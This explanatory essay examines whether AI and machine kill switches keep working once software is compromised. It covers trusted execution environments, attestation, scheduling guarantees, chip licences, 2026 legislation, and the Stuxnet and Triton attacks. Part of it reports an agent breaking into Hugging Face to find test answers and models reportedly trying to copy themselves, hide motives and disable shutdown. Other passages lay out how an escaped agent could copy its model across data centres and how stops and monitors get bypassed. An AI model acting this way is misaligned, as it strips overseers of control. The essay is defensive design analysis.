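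A trusted execution environment separates the relay program's code and memory from the operating system while both are in use. The same survey defines it as a "tamper-resistant processing environment", without naming an attacker in the definition. *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (2026) is more exact and lists three properties:

- Isolation: ordinary software cannot reach the protected code and data, even if the operating system is fully compromised.
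- Integrity: untrusted software cannot modify the protected code or its state.
- Confidentiality: untrusted software cannot learn secrets such as keys.

Availability, meaning that the protected program runs when needed, is not on the list. A relay program with all three properties could stay intact but never run, and so never open the relay.

Isolation also depends on careful software at the boundary between protected and unprotected code. In *Interface Sanitization and Real-Time Scheduling for Enclaved Execution*, Alder, Piessens and colleagues (2023) examined the software that protects programs inside Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment for larger processors. They found that much of it did not reset the processor's settings for decimal arithmetic on entry, so protected code could start with settings chosen by an attacker. A stop that compares a sensor reading with a limit depends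 on correct arithmetic. Using their automated tool, Pandora, they later found more flaws in several of these packages.

A secure element is a separate chip that stores a key and signs data on request without ever releasing the key, so an attacker who controls the arm's main processor cannot copy it. The attacker can still send the element data to sign, however, and without independent information the element cannot distinguish those requests from legitimate ones.

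Attestation lets a remote verifier check what software a device has loaded. The verifier sends a challenge, and a root of trust on the device computes an authenticated digest of the challenge and the program memory. The verifier then compares the digest with the expected value. This lets the operator refuse to trust an arm that has loaded the wrong software, but it has no effect on the relay.

### How DICE ties a key to the firmware

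Xu and colleagues use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for attestation in CIDER. DICE needs little hardware beyond a 256-bit secret, different in every device, and a latch that can make the secret unreadable until the next reset.

Let K be the secret, F the firmware and H(F) its hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the firmware. G is a procedure that always generates the same pair of keys from the same inputs. DICE creates two pairs:

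DeviceID keys = G(K)

Alias keys = G(K, H(F))

The DeviceID keys stay the same for the life of the device. The alias keys change with every version of the firmware. The process works like this:

1. After a reset, the first code to run reads K and locks the latch over it.
2. It computes H(F) and generates both pairs of keys.
3. With the DeviceID private key, it signs a certificate that links the alias public key to H(F).
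4. It deletes K and the DeviceID private key from working memory.
5. It gives the alias private key and the certificate to the firmware, then starts the firmware.
6. When the owner's server sends a nonce, the firmware signs it with the alias private key and returns it with the certificate.

The server checks that the certificate comes from a known device, that the hash is approved, and that the signature covers the nonce it just sent. If an attacker changes the arm's firmware and restarts it, the hash changes, so the firmware receives a different alias key and a certificate containing the new hash. It cannot calculate the old alias key because the latch blocks access to K.

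This argument has a gap if the attacker broke into the old firmware first. The old firmware held its alias private key while running, so the attacker could have copied it. Changed firmware could then sign the server's nonces with the stolen key and attach the old certificate. Restarting the device does not help, because the same firmware always receives the same alias key. The owner has to withdraw approval from the old hash and install a new version. DICE therefore prevents changed firmware from presenting the old identity only if the old firmware's key was not stolen.

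### The right program can do the wrong thing

A hash shows which program a device has loaded, but not that the program is correct. If the manufacturer's approved version contains a flaw, every arm that runs it will still pass attestation, including any that an attacker has already compromised through the flaw.

The attacker may not even need to change the program. Caulfield and colleagues illustrate this with a small program that has two legitimate paths. It runs code blocks A, B, E and D or blocks A, C, F and D, depending on whether a request is authorised. An attacker who corrupts its working data makes the program jump from E to C, so it follows the path A, B, E, C, F, D. All of these instructions belong to the approved program, so the hash of the program memory does not change.

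Morbitzer, Kopf and Zieris (2022), in *GuaranTEE*, point out that trusted execution environments offered by cloud providers attest only the state at launch. Their system adds control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes and which Caulfield and colleagues also use in TRACES. They built it with Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud and also put the monitoring software in trusted execution environments, so that a malicious administrator cannot switch it off unnoticed. This kind of record would reveal the jump from E to C, but it could still miss an attack that changes a number, such as the arm's maximum speed, without changing the program's path.

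A compromised device can also withhold the record. The operator can infer from the missing report that something is wrong, but the arm keeps moving in the meantime. TRACES avoids this problem with a protected timer that can always interrupt the application, a safeguard most attestation systems lack. Arm's TrustZone for microcontrollers gives protected code a separate interrupt table that ordinary software cannot change.

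### Why isolated code may never run

In many designs, the ordinary operating system decides when the isolated program runs. Habeeb and Chen (2026), in *Ringmaster*, list what a hostile operating system can do without reading or changing protected memory. It can kill the process or delay fetching a page of memory that the program needs. If the program requests data from a file or the network, the operating system can withhold it, and a conventional program will wait forever.

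There are two ways to install a check on the arm's movements. In the first, the operating system sends each command to an isolated checker and passes it on to the motor if the checker approves. An attacker who controls the operating system can skip the checker and send commands straight to the motor. In the second, only isolated code can reach the motor, so forbidden commands cannot reach it. The second design satisfies Anderson's 1972 requirement that the check always be invoked. But if the operating system stops calling the checker while the motor is turning, the motor may keep following its last command.

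*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) describes a check on motor commands that relies on hardware such as TrustZone, tested on a robotic vehicle. *CyFence* applies a similar check to control loops, including those of industrial robots, and explains that most earlier proposals were too slow for machines with strict deadlines. Both checks are useful against false commands, but to stop a machine after the commands cease, the checker needs its own timer and guaranteed processor time.

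*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) addresses how to prove that a protected task has run. Such proof does not fill this gap either, because a receipt for opening the relay is available only after the relay program has run.

The hardware can often do more than builders use it for. Habeeb and Chen had trouble finding real products that use a trusted execution environment to keep a time-critical program running. In deployed machines, they mostly saw it used for secure boot and cryptography. Feng and colleagues report that companies developing AI-driven robots focus on precision and cost and often add security as an afterthought.

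### Guaranteeing a turn on the processor

RT-TEE, a design from 2022, adds the missing guarantee to TrustZone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, who are not the team behind *Governable AI*, explain that it needs three things from the hardware:

- a way to control which software can use which devices
- a protected timer that takes the processor back from untrusted software
- a clock that software cannot alter

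The scheduler, which allocates processor time, has two layers. The top layer divides the time between the protected side and the ordinary side, and each side has its own scheduler for its tasks. Only the top layer and the protected scheduler belong to the trusted computing base, so the ordinary scheduler can be as complicated as Linux needs. A compromised Linux can waste its own share of the time but cannot take more.

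To stop a machine, the protected code needs access to the sensors and motors as well as processor time. RT-TEE therefore checks every request to use a device and prevents untrusted tasks from occupying one for long. Device drivers would add a lot of trusted code, so the system records the messages a driver sends in normal operation and replays them when the protected code needs the device.

In the demonstration, run in a simulator with recorded flight data, the attacker halved the processor's speed while a drone was working out its position. The protected code remained intact and kept the same share of processor time, but it could do only half as much computation per second. Under OP-TEE, a common open-source operating system for TrustZone, the estimated course deviated by more than three metres at one stage, enough for the drone to hit machinery in the factory hall. RT-TEE blocked the change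 of speed while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small. The result covers only one known attack, but it shows how an attacker can defeat a program without breaking its isolation.

A drone's vision software may run on a graphics processor, which RT-TEE does not schedule. Wang's *My Research* describes AvaGPU, a 2023 design that extends RT-TEE's guarantee to graphics-processor tasks.

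Aion, by Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2021), is designed for much smaller processors running several protected programs that must also be protected from one another. GAROTA's trusted code can keep the processor indefinitely, which is acceptable if it is the only such program. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* fixes one side effect by having the protected code correct the operating system's clock afterwards. But if the arm's relay program shares the processor with another company's protected billing program, neither should be able to delay the other.

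Aion puts the scheduler in its own protected region. According to the published code, sancus-tee's *Sancus-enabled RIOT*, the scheduler has exclusive control of the timer, and modified hardware limits how long any program can run without interruption. The hardware protects each program's memory, and the scheduler makes sure each program gets its turn. Alder and colleagues report that protected programs start after a predictable delay even if an attacker can run any code on the device. The guarantee covers a limited number of protected programs.

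A simplified calculation shows why the number has to be limited. Suppose any program can hold the processor for at most a, and each of n protected programs then uses at most q before the next one runs. The relay program waits at most

a + (n − 1)q

plus the scheduler's own time. With a = 1 millisecond, q = 2 milliseconds and ten programs, the wait is 19 milliseconds. With 300 programs it is 599 milliseconds, more than the half second that FME allows before a wireless machine has to begin stopping. The dissertation by Alder and colleagues describes the work as a first step towards using these protections in machines with strict deadlines.

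Ringmaster, the newest of these designs, is for machines whose critical programs also need a network and a file system. Linux provides both, but Habeeb and Chen assume that an attacker controls it. They reverse the usual arrangement by running Linux as one task under a small protected operating system, with a fixed amount of processor time. A protected timer interrupts Linux when that time runs out. Critical programs leave requests for Linux in a shared queue and continue without waiting. They reach essential devices, such as the serial line to a drone's autopilot, through small drivers in the protected system.

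Habeeb and Chen define timeliness as a game in which a protected program has to send a valid message within time T, but the attacker holds the message. Checking and sending it takes at most T/2, so the program can wait for the attacker until T/2 and then send a backup message if nothing valid has arrived. On the arm, this would be a default-off stop inside the main processor. The expected message would be permission to continue, and the backup would be an order to open the relay. With T set to half a second, the program would wait for 250 milliseconds and then have another 250 to act.

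They tested the system on a drone whose route planner had to avoid an obstacle that appeared during the flight. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, killing it made the drone fail the test. When it ran under Ringmaster, the team could not make the drone hit the obstacle by using up the system's resources, killing the planner's helper process in Linux or crashing Linux. The protection reduced data throughput by between 0 and 3 per cent compared with an unprotected program.

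The conditions are substantial, though. The protected operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, which the team tested but did not prove correct. Linux has nearly 40 million lines, while CIDER's trusted code is somewhat smaller than the protected system. The processor must also prevent Linux from changing its power supply, voltage and clock speed. Habeeb and Chen exclude physical attacks. They also leave it to other research to prevent Linux from slowing the protected code through their shared cache or memory, which is a weakness in a design meant to meet deadlines.

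Intel SGX is unsuitable for Ringmaster because it leaves control of devices and interrupts to the ordinary operating system. Work on the idea using TrustZone extends beyond one laboratory. *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn’t able to*, a talk at the open-source developer conference FOSDEM, presented a real-time scheduler inside OP-TEE.

### How a default-off stop makes a key useful

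A secure element cannot open a relay just by holding a key. It can affect the arm if the arm needs something that only the key can produce. CIDER's authenticated watchdog timer creates that need if it controls the relay, because only signed tickets keep the timer from running out. The operator can keep the signing key in a secure element at its own site and have the server refuse a ticket whenever the attestation report is missing or shows the wrong firmware. Malware that withholds the report then stops the arm. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish attestation, which lets a server identify a device's software, from dominance, which lets the server dictate it.

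Where the key is kept matters as much as which chip holds it. If the secure element sits in the arm's own cabinet and signs whatever the main processor sends, compromised software can renew its permission forever without having access to the key. To prevent this, a secure element in the cabinet must be able to refuse to sign based on a signal that bypasses the upper software, such as one from a wire connected directly to the stop button.

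This arrangement also limits the damage from a physical attack. The timer needs only the operator's public key, so an attacker who takes one timer apart finds nothing that would forge tickets for other arms. If 1,000 arms instead shared one secret, and extracting it took $300 of equipment, as in the attack on the Dallas chip, the equipment would cost 30 cents per arm. With separate secrets, the attacker would have to repeat the extraction on each arm. Anderson and Kuhn advise designers to ensure that losing a moderate number of accessible devices is not a disaster, and to reduce universal secrets to a few signing keys under strong protection. In this arrangement, the operator's signing key becomes the most valuable target for theft.

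An attacker who takes over the approved firmware while it runs, without changing the stored copy, will still pass attestation and receive tickets. As with AI chip licences, the attacker can keep control until someone detects the compromise and the last ticket expires. The stop guarantees that the operator's refusal takes effect, but the operator needs another source of information to know when to refuse.

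All the designs described so far, including those with proofs, are conditional in the sceptics' sense. They differ in the attacker they assume and in how much has to work for the assurance to hold. Only the embedded security blocks and FlexHEG are meant to withstand an owner with physical access to the hardware.

| Design | Attacker it allows for | What must work correctly | What must stay secret for the stop to work |
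|---|---|---|---|
| Grenade timer | A malicious program on the processor | Counter, reset wire, start-up code | Nothing |
| CIDER | A remote attacker in control of the firmware | Latches, timer, critical part of CIDER's code, owner's server | Device secret, server's signing key |
| GAROTA | All software outside the trusted code | Processor, monitor circuit, trusted code | Nothing, if a sensor or timer is the trigger |
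| Timed restarts | All software that runs between restarts | Restart timer, read-only storage, sensors, safety controller, equations for the machine | Nothing |
| Embedded security blocks | The chip's owner, with about a billion dollars | Blocks on every necessary path, authoriser | Authoriser's signing key |
| FlexHEG | The chip's owner | Enclosure, guarantee processor and its firmware | Licence-signing key |
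| *Governable AI* | An AI of unlimited intelligence, through software and networks only | Trusted platform, Linux kernel, checking module, rules | Keys that sign the module and rules |
| RT-TEE | The main operating system | Device isolation, protected timer, fixed clock, trusted schedulers, device checks | Nothing |
| Aion | Any code outside the protected scheduler, including other protected programs | Modified processor, protected scheduler | Nothing |
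| Ringmaster | The Linux kernel | Memory and device isolation, protected timer, control of power and clock speed, 28,000-line operating system | Nothing |

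## The view that the stop is not the weakest part

Some critics will grant that the relay on the factory robot arm opens whenever it should, whatever the upper software does, but still expect people to get hurt. Somebody has to notice the danger before anyone triggers the stop, and the machine has to be harmless once it has stopped. The harmful software may also be running somewhere else, or the wrong person may control the stop button.

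### A danger that nobody sees

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard example of a hidden danger. It attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it made the control system run the centrifuges outside their safe limits while the control room saw readings from normal operation. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer who analysed the program, concluded that the false readings were meant to keep the automatic safety functions, as well as the operators, from detecting the danger. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the attack may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Building Stuxnet probably took the resources of a state, but the attack disproved the simple assumption that the readings showed what the machines were doing.

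The formula for a stop that survives compromise doesn't cover this case. It promises a safe state after a trigger, so if the trigger never comes, the formula is true and useless. The same goes for the guaranteed trigger that Aliaj and colleagues proved for GAROTA. People who work near a machine want something stronger:

hazard(t) → safe(t + D + T)

Here D is the time from the start of the danger to the trigger, and T is still the time from the trigger to the safe state. Even if a perfect relay makes T short, an attacker who controls the readings can make D very long.

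The usual reply is to add a sensor that the upper software cannot tamper with and wire it directly to the stop, roughly as in GAROTA's temperature alarm. Even Natanz had an independent sensor of a kind in its staff's hearing. Langner noted in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the machines change speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

On the robot arm, a speed sensor at each joint could open the relay without relying on the motor controller, but it would detect only excessive speed. To stop an arm moving towards a worker at a permitted speed, the builder would need a second sensor, such as a light beam across the entrance to the work area. An attacker near the machine might also make a sensor give false readings. Abdi and colleagues assume that this does not happen in their restart method.

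AI systems are harder to cover in this way, because no instrument measures the purpose of a model's actions. A separate device could record how much data leaves a data centre or how much power the chips draw. It would detect a large theft of data, but its readings might not show whether a model was testing a customer's network for flaws or attacking someone else's.

Default-off stops are another reply, but they solve only part of this problem. They stop the machine when evidence of safety is missing, which defeats malware that merely goes silent but not malware that sends false evidence. If the operator's server renews the arm's permission whenever the reported temperature is normal, a compromised controller can keep the arm running by reporting a normal temperature. To prevent this, the renewal has to depend on an independent sensor, or something has to interrupt the machine on schedule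 even when everything looks fine, as timed restarts do.

### Machines that cannot simply be switched off

Cutting the power makes a robot arm with good brakes harmless, but it is dangerous for an airliner in flight or a ventilator breathing for a patient. Switching off a power grid stops whatever its compromised software was doing but leaves everyone without electricity, and recovery is slow because most power stations need outside power to start.

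For machines like these, a stop has to hand control to something simpler. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, takes a similar view of AI systems. In an interview with Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), he describes a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop a system, isolate it or reduce its functions safely. The table gives typical fallbacks for the three machines.

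| Machine | What takes over | What it depends on | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | A simpler flight controller, then the pilots | Sensors, power and working control surfaces | Until the landing |
| Ventilator | A valve that opens to room air, then a nurse with a hand-operated bag | A patient who can breathe alone, or a nurse within minutes | Until staff bring another ventilator |
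| Power grid | Local protection devices and manual control | Staff at the substations and a working telephone line | Days, perhaps with some customers cut off |

A fallback answers the objection but enlarges the trusted computing base. The arm's stop needs a relay and brakes, while the airliner's needs a second controller that can fly the plane. The fallback also has a time limit, so people have to land the aircraft or replace the ventilator before it runs out.

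The same difficulty arises when a business or a hospital depends on an AI model. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and tells organisations to plan for one. An operator might switch its customers to an earlier version of the model. This works if the fault is new, but the earlier version may contain the same flaw that an attacker is using.

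### What false stops cost

Stops also act when nothing is wrong. If each machine of a certain type stops without cause once in 10,000 days on average, or about once in 27 years, the owner of a single machine may never see it happen, but the owner of 10,000 machines will see it about once a day.

If each false stop costs €10,000 in lost production, this fleet loses €10,000 a day, or €3.65 million a year. The stop still pays for itself if it prevents at least one €10 million accident somewhere in the fleet every 1,000 days.

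The calculation changes when stopping is dangerous. Suppose the machines are ventilators and one in 1,000 handovers to a nurse ends in a death. The fleet's false stops would then kill about one patient every 1,000 days, and the stop would have to save more lives than that to be worth having.

People also learn from false stops to ignore real ones. If there is one false stop a day and a genuine attack triggers one stop a year, 365 of the year's 366 stops are false. Staff who restart the machine without checking the cause will be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

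Engineers in chemical plants and refineries reduce false stops by fitting three sensors and stopping the process only when two agree. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days and stays faulty for a day, until somebody replaces it. The chance that two of the three are faulty on the same day is about

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

With 10,000 machines, this comes to one false stop about every nine years. The arrangement also misses fewer real dangers. If a single sensor misses one danger in 100, two or more of the three will miss about three in 10,000.

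Both results require the sensors to fail independently, but a bad batch, a shared power supply or an attacker can affect two at once. Voting among sensors also does not protect a default-off stop whose renewals all come from one server. If that server fails, all 10,000 machines may halt within the same minute, which would overwhelm a hospital that could cope with losing one ventilator a day. Several independent servers or a reserve of permission like the one for AI chips would make this less likely.

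### Software that runs in several places

Opening the arm's relay stops the arm but doesn't affect a copy of the same malicious program in the arm next to it, and an AI system can spread much further. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but calls a worldwide shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". Tools for isolating a system help only if the defenders know where it is running.

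In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed one of those incidents, in which an autonomous agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Semafor, the agent was looking for the answers to a test of its hacking ability. Semafor also reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown. Such attempts may fail, but if a model did copy itself to other servers, a switch on the original ones could not stop the copy.

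How much a switch can stop depends on how the agent works. If the developer runs the model and the agent consults it over the internet, the developer can cut off access, and the agent can make no further plans. But ordinary programs the agent has already started on other people's computers will keep running. If somebody has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or the developer has published them, the developer's switch does not affect copies running elsewhere.

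In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) conclude that different incidents need different switches. A criminal who uses a commercial model is fairly easy to cut off, for instance by blocking an account or an internet address. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and the organisations taking them would have to coordinate.

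They distinguish levels of intervention, from chips and power supplies to software and networks. Each level has an owner with the technical ability to act, who may not be the model's developer, and each offers narrow and broad actions. Suppose an agent has escaped from a test, rented servers and copied its model to a second data centre. A response along these lines might look like this:

| What is still running | Who can stop it | Narrow action | Broad action |
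|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | Its developer | Block the agent's account | Stop the model for every customer |
| Programs on rented servers | The cloud company | Shut down those servers | Close all accounts that behave similarly |
| Traffic to the victims | Network operators | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
| The copied model | The second data centre's operator | Disconnect the chips it uses | Disconnect the whole data centre |

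Feldgoise and colleagues want several practical questions answered before anyone issues an order: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that measure, how the authorities can contact them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. These questions have little to do with whether a circuit withstands attack, but answering them adds to the time before the harm ends.

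Coordination is a weak point because the stop is complete only when the last owner has acted. If ten organisations must act and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

Still, the defenders can eliminate the copies without stopping them all at once. If a copy survives for τ hours on average and starts a new one every c hours, it leaves τ/c successors on average. With τ = 24 and c = 12, each copy leaves two and the number grows. If the defenders cut τ to six hours, each leaves an average of half a successor and the copies die out. However, a copy that hides and does nothing could last much longer.

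Stops inside AI chips deal with a copied model better than a switch at the developer's site does, because the copy needs chips to run on. The authoriser can refuse new licences without knowing where the copy is, provided it knows which chips to refuse or is willing to refuse them all. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip should need a message from the authorities each minute to keep running, whereas Petrie suggests licences that last several days. Even a one-minute limit would not affect older chips without the circuit, or models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

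### Who holds the button

Whoever controls a stop that nobody can bypass can also use it to do harm. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against chip kill switches in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that building them in would create a permanent flaw outside the user's control and help hackers and hostile governments. He argued that people accept being able to wipe a lost phone because the feature is optional and the owner controls it.

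Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the United States government promoted in 1993. The government would have had access to the keys so that it could decrypt messages with legal permission. Researchers found flaws in the scheme, buyers distrusted it, and the government gave it up. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, though that doesn't make the security argument wrong. Chinese officials had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China, and customers may avoid hardware that a foreign government can turn off.

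The argument applies best to a stop on command. If one secret key can halt every chip, whoever steals it can halt the chips that hospitals, banks and laboratories use, all at once. With default-off licences, a stolen key only lets the thief keep chips running, which weakens control but doesn't cause a mass shutdown. To halt the chips, an attacker has to prevent renewals, for example by flooding the authoriser's servers or pressuring the authoriser.

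Shared keys are the usual answer to the worry about a single controller. In a threshold signature scheme, n parties each hold a share of a signing key, and it takes at least k of them together to produce a valid signature. The signature looks the same as an ordinary one, so each chip still needs only one public key and the same small circuit to check it.

For default-off licences, forging permission requires k shares. Blocking permission requires n − k + 1 parties to refuse or be out of action, because fewer than k then remain. Making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. Suppose there are five parties, each with a one per cent chance of losing its share to a thief and a one per cent chance of being unavailable when a renewal is due, all independently:

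| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge a licence | Chance that nobody can renew one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | About 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 20 |

Three of five is a sensible choice if both failures are about equally bad. The designers might prefer two for chips in hospitals, and perhaps four for chips that train the most dangerous models.

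This answers much of Nvidia's objection, but not all of it. Shared keys do not help if a flaw in the circuit on the chip lets an attacker halt the chip without a signature. The five parties are also not independent if one government can give orders to all of them. Spreading the shares over several countries would reduce that risk, but each government would then have to accept that foreigners could outvote it on chips in its own territory. Reber's complaint that the owner loses control also stands, because the design is meant to take control away from a dishonest owner.

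Other people worry that whoever controls the stop won't use it. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when building one is trivial, because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors. Nitzberg adds that somebody would have to decide before knowing all the facts. A company is therefore likely to use its stop too late, while a government could abuse one for political ends. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize lawmakers for leaving unclear who orders a shutdown, what gets shut off and when that is justified.

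### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

The most detailed proposal in the United States is U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain a "technical capability" to do four things:

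- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Companies would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The definition covers unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also covers a system that pursues goals its developer and operator did not intend, conceals its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or interferes with a lawful shutdown.

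If the department determines that such an incident has occurred, it may order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu describes the approach as graduated, with restrictions first and a shutdown as the last resort. The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and can go to court within 60 days. A request to reconsider does not suspend the order.

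So the government would decide and the company would operate the switch. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day in fines. If its system earned $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the company would have a strong financial reason to obey. If the system earned $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, the company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut the system down.

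The bill addresses the safe-state problem. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as slowing a system down or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The bill is weaker on the signal. The department can issue an order only after it has found that an incident occurred, and it may depend on the company's report to find out. If a system successfully hides its behaviour, the company has nothing to report. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The law might therefore not have applied to that breach, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced. Lawyers could argue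 that it would have applied, because the bill says that red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, takes place in a controlled environment, and an agent that breaks into another company has left that environment.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress.

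A Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the decision to the companies. Its sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, said anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States should have to include a kill switch. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and another Republican, Rand Paul, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Paul's concern about broad wording is fair, and cost and revenue thresholds like those in Lieu's bill are one way to address it.

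Two more bills followed in the House. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the government's standards institute develop guidelines for controlling AI agents. McEachran reports that Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September.

An executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September asks experts to consider an AI kill switch but does not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. This is less than the headlines suggest. The order revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch, as Kuang (2026) explains in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. It also tells a state agency to speed up the implementation of recent AI oversight laws, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill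 Switch’* (2026).

The state named four of those experts on 23 September. The proposals under consideration include independent inspectors inside AI companies and an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is the problem of reach again, applied to a whole country. It is a good reason not to rely on a national switch alone, but a weaker reason to have none, since a British switch could still halt a dangerous system in a British data centre.

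None of these measures, as written or as their sponsors describe them, requires a stop to keep working when an attacker or the AI itself controls the software around it. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, because it requires companies to report sabotage of a shutdown as an incident. But a company could apparently satisfy its "technical capability" requirement with a program that runs on the same servers and operating system as the model. The bill also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, and a shutdown that fails during an attack could well be such a defect.

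The department could close this gap in its rules, or recommend a stronger design in the voluntary standards that the bill requires it to publish. Congress could also close it by adding a clause that requires the shutdown to work even when the model and its operating system are under hostile control. In California, Jason Goldman, an adviser to the governor, has named "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions that the order addresses.

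## Whether compromised software can reach the stop through shared parts

No program can reach a button that directly breaks the robot arm's relay circuit. But a plain button can't slow the arm gently, react to a light beam or alert the control room when somebody presses it. Builders who want these functions connect the stop to other equipment, and builders who want to save money put it on the same chip as the software it has to stop. Supporters of small separate hardware believe a careful designer can still isolate the stop from the software above it, while sceptics expect the designer to overlook a connection.

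### What stops share with the software above them

Sharing a part does no harm if every misuse of it halts the machine, but most shared parts can be misused in both harmless and harmful ways. The table shows this for an arm whose relay needs current to stay closed.

| Shared part | Misuse that halts the arm | Misuse that defeats the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Crashing the stop's program, if a crash opens the relay | Changing the stop's program or its limits |
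| Power control | Cutting the relay's supply | Putting the stop's timer to sleep while the relay is closed |
| Clock | Speeding up the timer | Slowing the timer or freezing it |
| Update channel | Installing a program that doesn't start | Installing a program that never opens the relay |
| Network | Blocking the renewals of a default-off stop | Blocking a stop command or forging a renewal |
| Maintenance computer | Switching the arm off | Reprogramming the stop with an engineer's own access |

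Only the misuses in the right-hand column keep a dangerous machine running. Those in the middle column cause lost production, though on a ventilator they could kill the patient.

Compromised software can sometimes reach even a hardware watchdog timer. MITRE's *Watchdog Timer (WDT)*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, lists settings an attacker could change, including how long the countdown lasts and what happens when it ends.

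Software gates for AI agents check each action before it takes effect. They share the most parts with the software they are meant to stop, because designs such as the one in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) trust the host that the agent runs on.

### How attackers reached a plant's safety controllers

Refineries and chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down when a pressure or temperature passes its limit. It is supposed to be independent of the ordinary control system, so that one fault cannot disable both.

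In 2017 attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they reached it by moving from the plant's office network through its control network. They then installed a program now known as Triton, which altered the in-memory firmware of the system's Schneider Electric Triconex controllers and gave the attackers complete remote control of them. The United States government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

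The most important shared part was the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The controllers accepted commands from it as legitimate. CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems* cites the security company FireEye, which found that the attackers had gained remote access to this workstation.

A US indictment alleges that the attackers designed the Triton malware to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware instead caused a fault that made the safety system shut the refinery down twice. No court has tested these allegations.

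The FBI attributes the fault to bugs in the malware. FireEye found that the controllers shut the process down after a check showed that the programs on their redundant processors did not match. Redundancy therefore exposed the attack, but a better-written version that changed every processor consistently might have passed the check.

Disabling a safety system does no damage while the process behaves normally. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes an American assessment that the danger comes from combining disabling the safety system with an attack on the process. At this plant, the attackers reached the safety system through the control network, so they could have used the same route for both attacks.

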